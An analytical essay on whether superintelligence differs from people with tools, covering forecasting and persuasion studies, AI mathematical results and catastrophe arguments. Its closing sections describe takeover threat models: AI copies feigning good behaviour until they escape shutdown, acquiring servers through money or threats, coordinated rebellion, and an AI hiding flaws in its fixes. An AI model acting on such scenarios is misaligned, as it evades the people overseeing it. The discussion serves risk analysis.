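A person and an AI working together can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is right on 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 questions, and the AI will be right on 18 of these. If the team always knew whom to believe, it would get 98 questions right. If it tossed a coin for each disagreement, it would get 85, fewer than the AI's 90. The team does better than the AI only if it settles at least 19 of the 26 disagreements correctly.

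It gets harder for a person to improve on an AI's answers by overruling it as the AI gets better. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time, and the person disagrees with 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. In 1,000 questions, the person would correctly disagree 8 times and wrongly disagree 198 times. Roughly the same thing happened in chess, where a grandmaster who overrules a modern program is nearly always wrong.

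Newer studies have found similar problems with language models. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors some difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a study of 1,298 members of the public who had to decide what was wrong with an imaginary patient. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. The people consulting the models often left out important details or failed to take in the answer.

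These teams had little practice, and the amateurs of 2005 won because they had a good method. With training, the doctors might have learned when to trust GPT-4. A person may also know something the AI can't find out, such as what a patient is too embarrassed to type. But people don't get the full benefit of an AI tool just by having it, and an AI acting alone loses nothing to such misunderstandings.

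### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that test their view directly. They predicted that AI will not do much better than people with training at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, above all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They made the same prediction about persuading people to do things that are against their own interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, says the predictions are already false or soon will be.

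Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tasks such as forecasting elections are unlike chess, where fast calculation gives a decisive advantage. They think that much of what decides an election can't be known in advance, and that good forecasters with simple software already predict nearly all of the rest. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It suggests that someone in 1980 would have set the limit at the level of professional pundits, that someone in 2010 would have set it at the level of the best individual forecasters, and that teams with better methods have since surpassed both. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed limit, since better polls make better forecasts possible, and that people can use those polls too.

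AI has since caught up with many good forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems finished second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had spent about four months predicting things like the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

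The Cup doesn't settle the prediction, because the people who enter are not necessarily the best. Many top forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the losers may have had AI tools too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post on the blog Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict tests. He still thinks AI is now close to human level. He says it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that for one question the company's system read election results in Amharic on an Ethiopian government website.

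Superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, are a harder test for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems now perform about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

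Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point matters because Narayanan and Kapoor specified teams. It also objects that many of the questions are not geopolitical, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

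A team of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that their lead was larger in the last two contests than in the first two. But all four took place before the systems that did so well in 2026 existed. In May 2026 the review estimated that individual AI systems without elaborate software would pass the professionals around June 2027 if progress continued at a constant rate.

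The AI systems' skill may also not be entirely their own. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer, for about half of its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than they would have by copying this price. None, including the superforecasters, had reliably done better.

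AI has not yet met the conditions that would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about forecasting. It has roughly matched trained individuals, but nobody has published results from a contest between the AI systems of 2026 and a team of top forecasters who also use AI. The institute plans to collect new predictions from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

Even if AI pulls ahead, its lead may look small. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) makes three rough guesses about the best possible forecaster, one based on how far chess programs have surpassed people. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens. On these guesses, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%.

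But 54% is better than it sounds. If an AI answers either 64% or 36% to every question where the market price implies 50%, and its probabilities match how often the events happen, its answers will average about 54% on the events that do happen. It will also pick the right side 64% of the time, while someone relying on the market would be right only half the time. Someone betting on a few hundred such questions would almost certainly make a lot of money, and a general with such forecasts would have a real advantage.

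AI forecasts are also much faster and cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For the price of one human forecast, an AI could work through a thousand possible moves by a rival. People with AI tools could do the same if they didn't review every answer.

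A leader choosing between two policies also has to predict what would happen under each, including the one not chosen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, it did much worse on questions about what would follow if something else happened than on ordinary questions. The experts the blog consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. This gives Barak and Edelman's human chief executive some advantage for now.

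### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that AI would be much better than people at manipulating others. They pointed out that being cleverer than a dog doesn't help much when you want it to give up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this on people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using far stronger human opponents than earlier studies had.

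The participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a conversation by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the randomly chosen online workers, whose top prize was £10. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale:

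| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change compared with unrelated chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

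The debaters had even chosen the topics. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues made for individual persuaders was reliably higher than the AI's.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its replies to about the same length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think the full-speed AI won by making more factual claims, about 37 in each conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

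The number of claims is probably only part of the explanation. The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, even though the AI still made about 12 claims per conversation and the paper's figures imply that the debaters made about 5. But the experiment does suggest that the AI used the same methods as good debaters and did much more with them in the same time.

In another experiment, 18 canvassers from a fundraising company that had worked for Save the Children competed with an AI to raise money for the charity. Each potential donor had a £1 bonus and could donate as much of it as they liked. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

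Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. To have lasting influence, an AI would probably have to keep talking to people.

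The human persuaders were well trained but had few tools. Each worked alone, without AI help during the conversation. They couldn't paste in text or start typing while their partner was writing, so they couldn't use prepared answers. A team of debaters with a shared file of facts might have closed part of the gap. Pasting in the AI's own replies would presumably have closed all of it, but the debater would then only have been relaying the AI's arguments.

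The study also didn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. Changing your mind about a policy usually does you no harm. Donating part of a £1 bonus does cost money, but most people who give to a children's charity wouldn't say they had been persuaded to act against their own interest. The result undermines the idea that AI can't surpass experts at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted something close to that, but the result doesn't refute their exact prediction.

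An earlier experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing it. More than 1,200 people took part in an online quiz that paid players for correct answers. A person or an AI tried to steer each player by text, sometimes towards the wrong answer. The AI was better than the human persuaders at this too, and the players it misled earned less. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with a cash incentive and no training. To test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction properly, somebody could repeat the quiz with teams of professional negotiators or salespeople, using software to help them.

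## What AI has done that people with earlier tools had not

An unsolved problem compares AI with everyone who has tried to solve it, using whatever tools they had, rather than only with the people who took part in a quiz or tournament. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but so did dozens of teenagers, and the problems had known solutions. In 2026 AI systems began to solve important problems that nobody had solved before.

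A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is very hard, or because hardly anybody has looked at it. When the research institute Epoch AI introduced a set of open problems in *FrontierMath*, it asked whether the problems that AI had already solved were significant, and how hard people had tried to solve them. Five questions are useful for judging any such result:

1. Had able people tried?
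2. For how long?
3. What did the AI add to what people gave it?
4. Who checked the result?
5. Could people have done it with more time?

The answers help separate four kinds of gain. An AI system may do familiar work faster, do it more cheaply, search more widely than people practically could, or find an idea that people had missed. Most real cases involve more than one of these.

### Familiar work done faster

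In 2026 AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, into another programming language. They converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days while one engineer supervised. Programmers do this kind of work all the time. One person translating 200 lines a day would need about 2,700 working days, or nearly 12 years, so a team of twelve could do it in about a year. The work is fairly easy to check, because the new version should give the same results as the old one on the same tests. The gain is almost entirely in speed, but that speed matters because few companies would spend a year on such a project.

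People with earlier tools could also translate a written proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimated how long people would need to translate a 166-page proof that OpenAI published in September. He started with a rule of thumb of 40 hours a page for an undergraduate textbook and multiplied it by 20 because research papers are denser, which gave 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest public model, took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and an hour of a large AI system's time is not comparable to an hour of one person's. But even if Cook's figure is ten times too high, the translation would have taken one person more than six years, and hardly anybody would have paid for it.

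AlphaFold is an older example, on a problem people had found much harder. From the early 1970s biologists tried to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. From 1994 they tested their methods every two years in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's predictions for roughly two thirds of the proteins were about as accurate as the measurements. By then laboratories had measured fewer than 200,000 structures in about fifty years. In 2022 Google DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. At 14,000 structures a year, laboratories would need more than 14,000 years to measure that many.

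People could therefore find the shape of nearly any one of these proteins, given months or years, but could not find them all. Prediction made finding shapes fast and cheap enough that biologists could look one up before deciding whether a protein was worth studying. Many of the predictions are less reliable than a measurement, so laboratories still check the ones that matter most.

### Searching where nobody had looked

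In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in widely used software. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code carefully, so able people had certainly looked for such flaws. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The programmers who maintain the software confirmed and fixed these flaws.

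Anthropic said it had run the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The security company AISLE later gave smaller models only the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had described, and several of these models recognised the problem. This suggests that much of Mythos Preview's advantage lay in finding the right place in a very large program. The comparison slightly favours the smaller models, because any flaw is easier to see once somebody has picked out the code that contains it. People could understand these flaws as soon as they saw them, and a patient enough reader could have found them decades ago.

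Company announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds in mathematics, because companies rarely announce their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) avoided this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing the problems in advance. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In August 2026, 652 were open. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he thought especially difficult and interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a good journal if a person settled it.

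According to Epoch AI's web page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet connection but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write a complete proof in Lean, which a separate program checks against the original statement. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%.

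By 29 October the number solved had risen to 17. Many of the solutions came in early October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. That is a lot of progress in two months, given Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty. The two figures don't measure the same thing, though, because OpenAI's model didn't have to keep to $300 a problem.

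It is also unclear how many of the 722 manuscripts anyone outside OpenAI has checked, and there seems to be no published check of the whole collection. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians at a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that AI companies were producing papers almost impossible for people to follow.

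Such a wide search is possible partly because of its low cost. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that an early version of Astra found ten new results for about $2,000 worth of computing. At about $200 per result, someone can try every problem on a list, while a mathematician has to choose carefully which one deserves a year of work.

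### A new idea about whole numbers

One result from the spring of 2026 contained an idea that mathematicians had missed. Liam Price, an amateur, gave ChatGPT Erdős Problem 1196 from Bloom's website. Heise's *Creative solution* reports that he didn't know what the problem was. A commenter in the forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* posted what appears to be his prompt, which included an instruction not to search the internet. ChatGPT returned a proof after 80 minutes.

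The problem is about *primitive* sets, in which no number divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} isn't, because 6 divides 30. Each number *n* in such a set gets a score of 1/(*n* log *n*), using the natural logarithm, so 10 gets about 0.043. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is very large, the scores can't add up to noticeably more than 1.

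Able people had tried to prove this. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a blog post reposted on bubbles.town, called it one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets. Jared Lichtman had got as far as proving a limit of about 1.4.

The new idea can be pictured as a random walk. The walk starts at an enormous number, and each step divides the current number by one of its prime or prime-power factors, chosen at random. From 60, for instance, it might go to 12 and then to 3. Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can land at most once on a primitive set, in which no number divides another. The probabilities of landing on each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.

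The remaining task is to choose the odds at each step so that the chance of landing on a large number *n* is very close to 1/(*n* log *n*). A set of weights that number theorists have used since the 19th century gives such odds. With these weights, a walk at 60 divides by 5 with probability log 5/log 60, or about 39%, by 3 with probability about 27%, and by 2 or 4 with probability about 17% each.

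Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), including Tao, Lichtman and Price, developed this method from the output of GPT-5.4 Pro, the model Price had used. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, they say that mathematicians seem to have overlooked the method since a 1935 paper by Erdős, and they use it to prove a second conjecture from 1966. Lean has verified the proof of Problem 1196, and people understand it well enough to extend it.

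Tao told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that the people who had studied the question "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The problem may have been easier than anyone expected. So the AI contributed a real idea, but people could have had it at any time in the previous sixty years. Like AlphaGo's move 37, the idea surprised experts, but they could follow it once they saw it.

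### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a *blowup*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving any of four versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow stays smooth, while C and D require an example of a blowup and allow a smooth outside force, such as stirring, to act on the fluid.

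On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an example that satisfies C and D. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had found it in 88 hours, sending each other 2.7 million messages. If every agent worked the whole time and did as much in an hour as a mathematician, that would equal about 440 years of full-time work by one mathematician.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the solution built on a method Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed, which produces blowups by combining infinitely many layers of fluid motion. By 2023 they had produced a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but it needed a jagged outside force. By 22 August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with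 several AI models, had a version with a smooth force.

OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of Clay's problems. The rumour later turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, assigned the different versions to different groups of agents and passed the best insights between groups. When the agents unexpectedly solved a version of the Euler problem, the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had also used drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in its coding tool. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the drafts before publication.

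Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since rewritten the proof for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes a spinning vortex that shrinks and speeds up. The vortex doesn't quite satisfy the equations on its own. It needs an extra push in a ring around its core, and a smooth outside force can't supply that push because it would become infinite at the moment of the blowup.

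*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* explains how the proof removes this push. The proof adds rapid ripples to the ring. A ripple that swings between +1 and −1 averages zero, but its square averages a half. The momentum that ripples carry depends on such products, so they can transport momentum even though they cancel out on average. The proof adjusts the ripples until this momentum replaces the push. Some error remains, and further rounds of correction shrink it until the outside force is smooth right up to the blowup.

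Mathematicians had used ripples similarly in other fluid problems, and Lei and Ren list many of the papers that did so. They also contrast the method with the layers that Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba used. So this looks like a new combination of existing ideas, found by a very wide and fast search. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba.

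On the fourth question, Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it isn't the same proof as the one in OpenAI's paper. They illustrate the danger with an invalid proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, which proves the theorem but by a different argument from the one they had supplied.

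In OpenAI's case, one step of the written proof needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. In another step, the two versions reach different bounds by different routes. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

By late November, Lean had verified the theorem and two mathematicians had worked through the written argument in detail, though their account was still a preprint. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be unhurried. Its rules require a solution to be in print for two years before it considers it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

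The version with no outside force, which is the one most people have in mind, is still uncertain. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of a blowup on 20 November, but according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they had not yet released a file of numerical data that others need to check it.

### An enzyme system and four years of earlier work

What the AI added is even harder to establish in biology. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

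The group says that able people had already tried, with some success. Claude may still have contributed something important, such as a connection the biologists had overlooked, or it may have reached a conclusion they would have reached themselves a few months later. Laboratory tests can confirm what the enzymes do, but to learn who worked that out, someone would have to compare everything the group told Claude with what Claude added.

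Until somebody does, this case is weaker evidence of a new idea than Problem 1196, where Price contributed almost nothing except the question. The most cautious reading is that Claude sped up research already under way.

### Whether more time would have been enough

On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of another of Clay's problems. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Nobody can test what more mathematicians would have achieved over the last fifty years, but experts sometimes have a good idea. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

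If Witten is right, the AI did what a larger group of people with the same skills could have done thirty years earlier. He expects the second half of the problem, which has no comparable work to build on, to take much longer. A committee of five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that its million lines of Lean code stated the right theorem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

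The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is the hardest case to explain as a matter of time. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. A slightly later article in the paper, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement, so it is not entirely clear how much outsiders have checked.

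Generations of able people had failed to prove the hypothesis. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case that he understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He doesn't yet fully understand the parts that Claude worked out. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds would take about 24 years of full-time work. But Alpöge says the code is full of rubbish, and he expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. If he is right, the important ideas may be short enough to teach. If no such route exists, this would be the best example so far of a proof that people can check by machine but not understand.

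### From these systems to a superintelligence

None of these results alone shows that AI differs from people in kind. People may be able to solve a problem that they have so far failed to solve. Problem 1196 is a clear example, because the missing idea fits into a paragraph. The cases are also a selected sample, since journalists write about the problems that AI solved and people had not, and rarely about the ones that people solved first.

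Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of coordinated experts, but no group of that size has ever worked on the Navier–Stokes equations. Most mathematicians work alone or in small teams, and avoid problems that might end their careers. Some of what AI adds may therefore be organisation and patience, which people could in principle supply themselves.

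The same facts don't prove that the difference is only one of degree. Anyone can claim that people would eventually have matched any AI success, because nobody can check. A fairer test would copy FrontierMath Erdős. Researchers could choose the problems beforehand, give them to human teams and AI systems with the same budget, and see which problems only one side solves. At $300 a problem, people would have very little time, so the test would have to be repeated with much larger budgets. If the list of problems that only AI solves shrank as the budget grew, the difference would look like one of speed and cost.

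Results from AI systems that are not superintelligent can set a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls them an "existence proof" that AI can make significant contributions to mathematical research, and a system that greatly exceeded people in nearly every field could presumably do at least as much. But these results can't set a maximum. GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of 68 Erdős conjectures in its official run, and AI did better within two months.

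Even limits that look mathematical can rest on unproven assumptions. On the same day as the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any method could solve certain logic problems. If the disproof is correct, a limit that computer scientists assumed would apply to every possible intelligence does not exist. That would not mean that such problems are easy or that encryption can be broken.

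AI's success in mathematics and software is also weak evidence about what it could do in medicine or politics, because those fields have nothing like the proof checker Lean, which can reject thousands of wrong attempts before a person has to look at one.

Mathematicians could measure how long people take to understand what AI finds. For Problem 1196, a paper explaining and extending the idea appeared within weeks. Lei and Ren finished their account of the Navier–Stokes proof in about two months. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had a full explanation in the first days, and Alpöge has promised to write one. Three cases that differ so much in difficulty can't establish a trend. But if explanations kept taking longer, even for problems of similar difficulty and with AI helping to write them, that would be evidence that AI was moving beyond what people can understand in practice.

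## Whether the danger depends on a difference in kind

AI could become dangerous long before its discoveries became too hard for people to understand. The usual argument that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe has four premises, and only the last might need a difference in kind:

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds an AI system that is better than people at tasks that bring power | A difference in degree |
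| The system makes plans, and either its own aims or its owner's are harmful | Neither, because this is about aims |
| It turns its abilities into power, such as money, weapons or control of computers | A large difference in degree may do |
| People with tools can't stop it in time | Disputed |

The first premise comes from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises. Carlsmith requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. This is a lower standard than Bostrom's, since the system could be worse than people at everything else. Carlsmith also requires it to make plans and to understand fairly accurately what it would gain from power over people, both of which human politicians can do.

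### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than we are. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asks who would win if AI systems attacked us, leaving aside why they would. He supposes that a company has built a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.

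Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each running copy uses 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If the training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies at once. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

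Both figures are rough guesses, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the company could still run 30 million. The copies could increase their numbers by earning money to rent more computers, or by finding ways to run on less computing power. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

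People could switch off the computers that AIs run on, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere to run where people can't do this. They might use money or threats to get people to rent servers and buy land for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. He compares this waiting to a revolution, in which most rebels avoid hopeless attacks until enough others will join them. People would probably see warning signs, but they might not have much time to act on them.

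The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that all the AIs would work together against us. If only a tenth of the 300 million rebelled, they would face 270 million equally capable AIs as well as humans. But if all of them rebelled, people would lose the tools they had planned to use for defense. Karnofsky says a balance of power between companies or countries would not help in that case. So the outcome depends more on how many AIs stay on our side than on the total number.

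Copies of one system would probably have the same faults, so they might be more likely to rebel together than the same number of people. Defenders could reduce this risk by using systems from several companies, though systems trained on similar data in similar ways might have similar faults. During a test in July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face, which didn't require any ability beyond human reach.

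### Ordinary mistakes at high speed

Even people who think a superintelligence would only be better equipment for ordinary thinking can consider it dangerous, because familiar faults could act faster and on a larger scale. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 has orders to complete a mission and to hide its purpose from the crew. It can't reconcile these orders, so it sets out to kill the crew. HAL can do this without superhuman reasoning because it controls the spaceship.

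Suppose a bank clerk misunderstands an instruction and makes one wrong payment a minute. If a colleague notices after 20 minutes, the bank has 20 payments to reverse. A program that makes the same mistake 10,000 times a minute will have made 200,000 wrong payments by then, although it is no worse at understanding instructions than the clerk.

According to a commentary from the publisher O'Reilly, apocalyptic fears about AI belong to science fiction, but scale is a risk in itself. In its example, employers who discriminated against qualified women and members of minorities used to have to reject them one at a time, while a biased hiring program can reject thousands at once.

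People can reverse a mistaken payment and sometimes compensate a wrongly rejected applicant. To cause a catastrophe, the program would have to control something whose effects nobody can undo, such as weapons, and do the damage before anyone could intervene. It could do that without any new way of thinking, but only if someone had given it that control or it had taken control itself.

### Defenders with the same tools

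The main reason to think a difference in kind matters is that defenders can also get speed and numbers. If an attacker has a million fast AI agents, a government can run a million too. Barak and Edelman relied on this when they argued that people with AI tools could compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from computer security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Programs called fuzzers feed software many unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. For years they have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and criminals can download fuzzers for free. But defenders can use them too, and usually know more about the systems they are testing, so fuzzers have become a standard defensive tool. An article in the online magazine Persuasion makes the same point about biology. An AI that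 could design a deadly virus could also help to develop a vaccine, perhaps one that worked against every virus of that type.

If an attacker had methods that defenders could not foresee, which is called Vingean unpredictability, extra speed would not help the defenders as much, because they wouldn't know what to look for. On this view, only an opponent with such methods could defeat people whose tools were otherwise as good as its own. But if the defenders had an AI of the same kind, it could look for those methods too, so the attacker's advantage would last only until somebody else had a similar system and could use it safely.

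One reply is that people can have the right tools and still be too slow. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after Moderna had tested it on thousands of people. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine in two seconds would have saved only two days out of eleven months, because the vaccine would still have needed testing, which someone releasing a virus can skip.

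Software has a similar problem. Suppose an attacker and a software company both use AI and find the same flaw on the same morning. The company writes a fix by the afternoon, but a hospital installs updates only once a month. The hospital could stay vulnerable for another 30 days, even though the company's AI was as good as the attacker's.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt new technology. When harmful programs first spread across the internet, defenders fell so far behind that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Defenders later recovered, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect that they could again. In the meantime, they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. This history is reassuring only about attacks that people can recover from.

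Another reply is that defenders might not be able to trust their own AI. Suppose it proposes 1,000 changes to a hospital's software, and an engineer can check five an hour. Checking them all would take five working weeks. If the engineer installs them without checking, the hospital is protected at once, but a dishonest AI could have hidden a new flaw in any of them. Defenders who can't trust their AI therefore have to work at about the speed of the people who check it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that requiring a person to approve every AI action usually fails, because either the person approves everything without thinking or a competitor with a less safe method wins.

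### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the argument for catastrophe for a different reason: they doubt that greater ability would turn into power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that the idea of superintelligence confuses people because it combines *capability* with *power*. They use "power" to mean the ability to change one's environment, while capability is roughly how well a system can do a task. A program might be able to run a bank perfectly, but it has no power over the bank's money until somebody gives it access.

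According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who fear superintelligence mainly about how capability leads to power. Those who fear it expect more capable systems to become more powerful almost automatically, so they concentrate on keeping such systems under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that laws, institutions and incentives determine how much power a capable system gets. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They also think that controlling AI wouldn't be especially difficult and wouldn't require giving it the right aims first.

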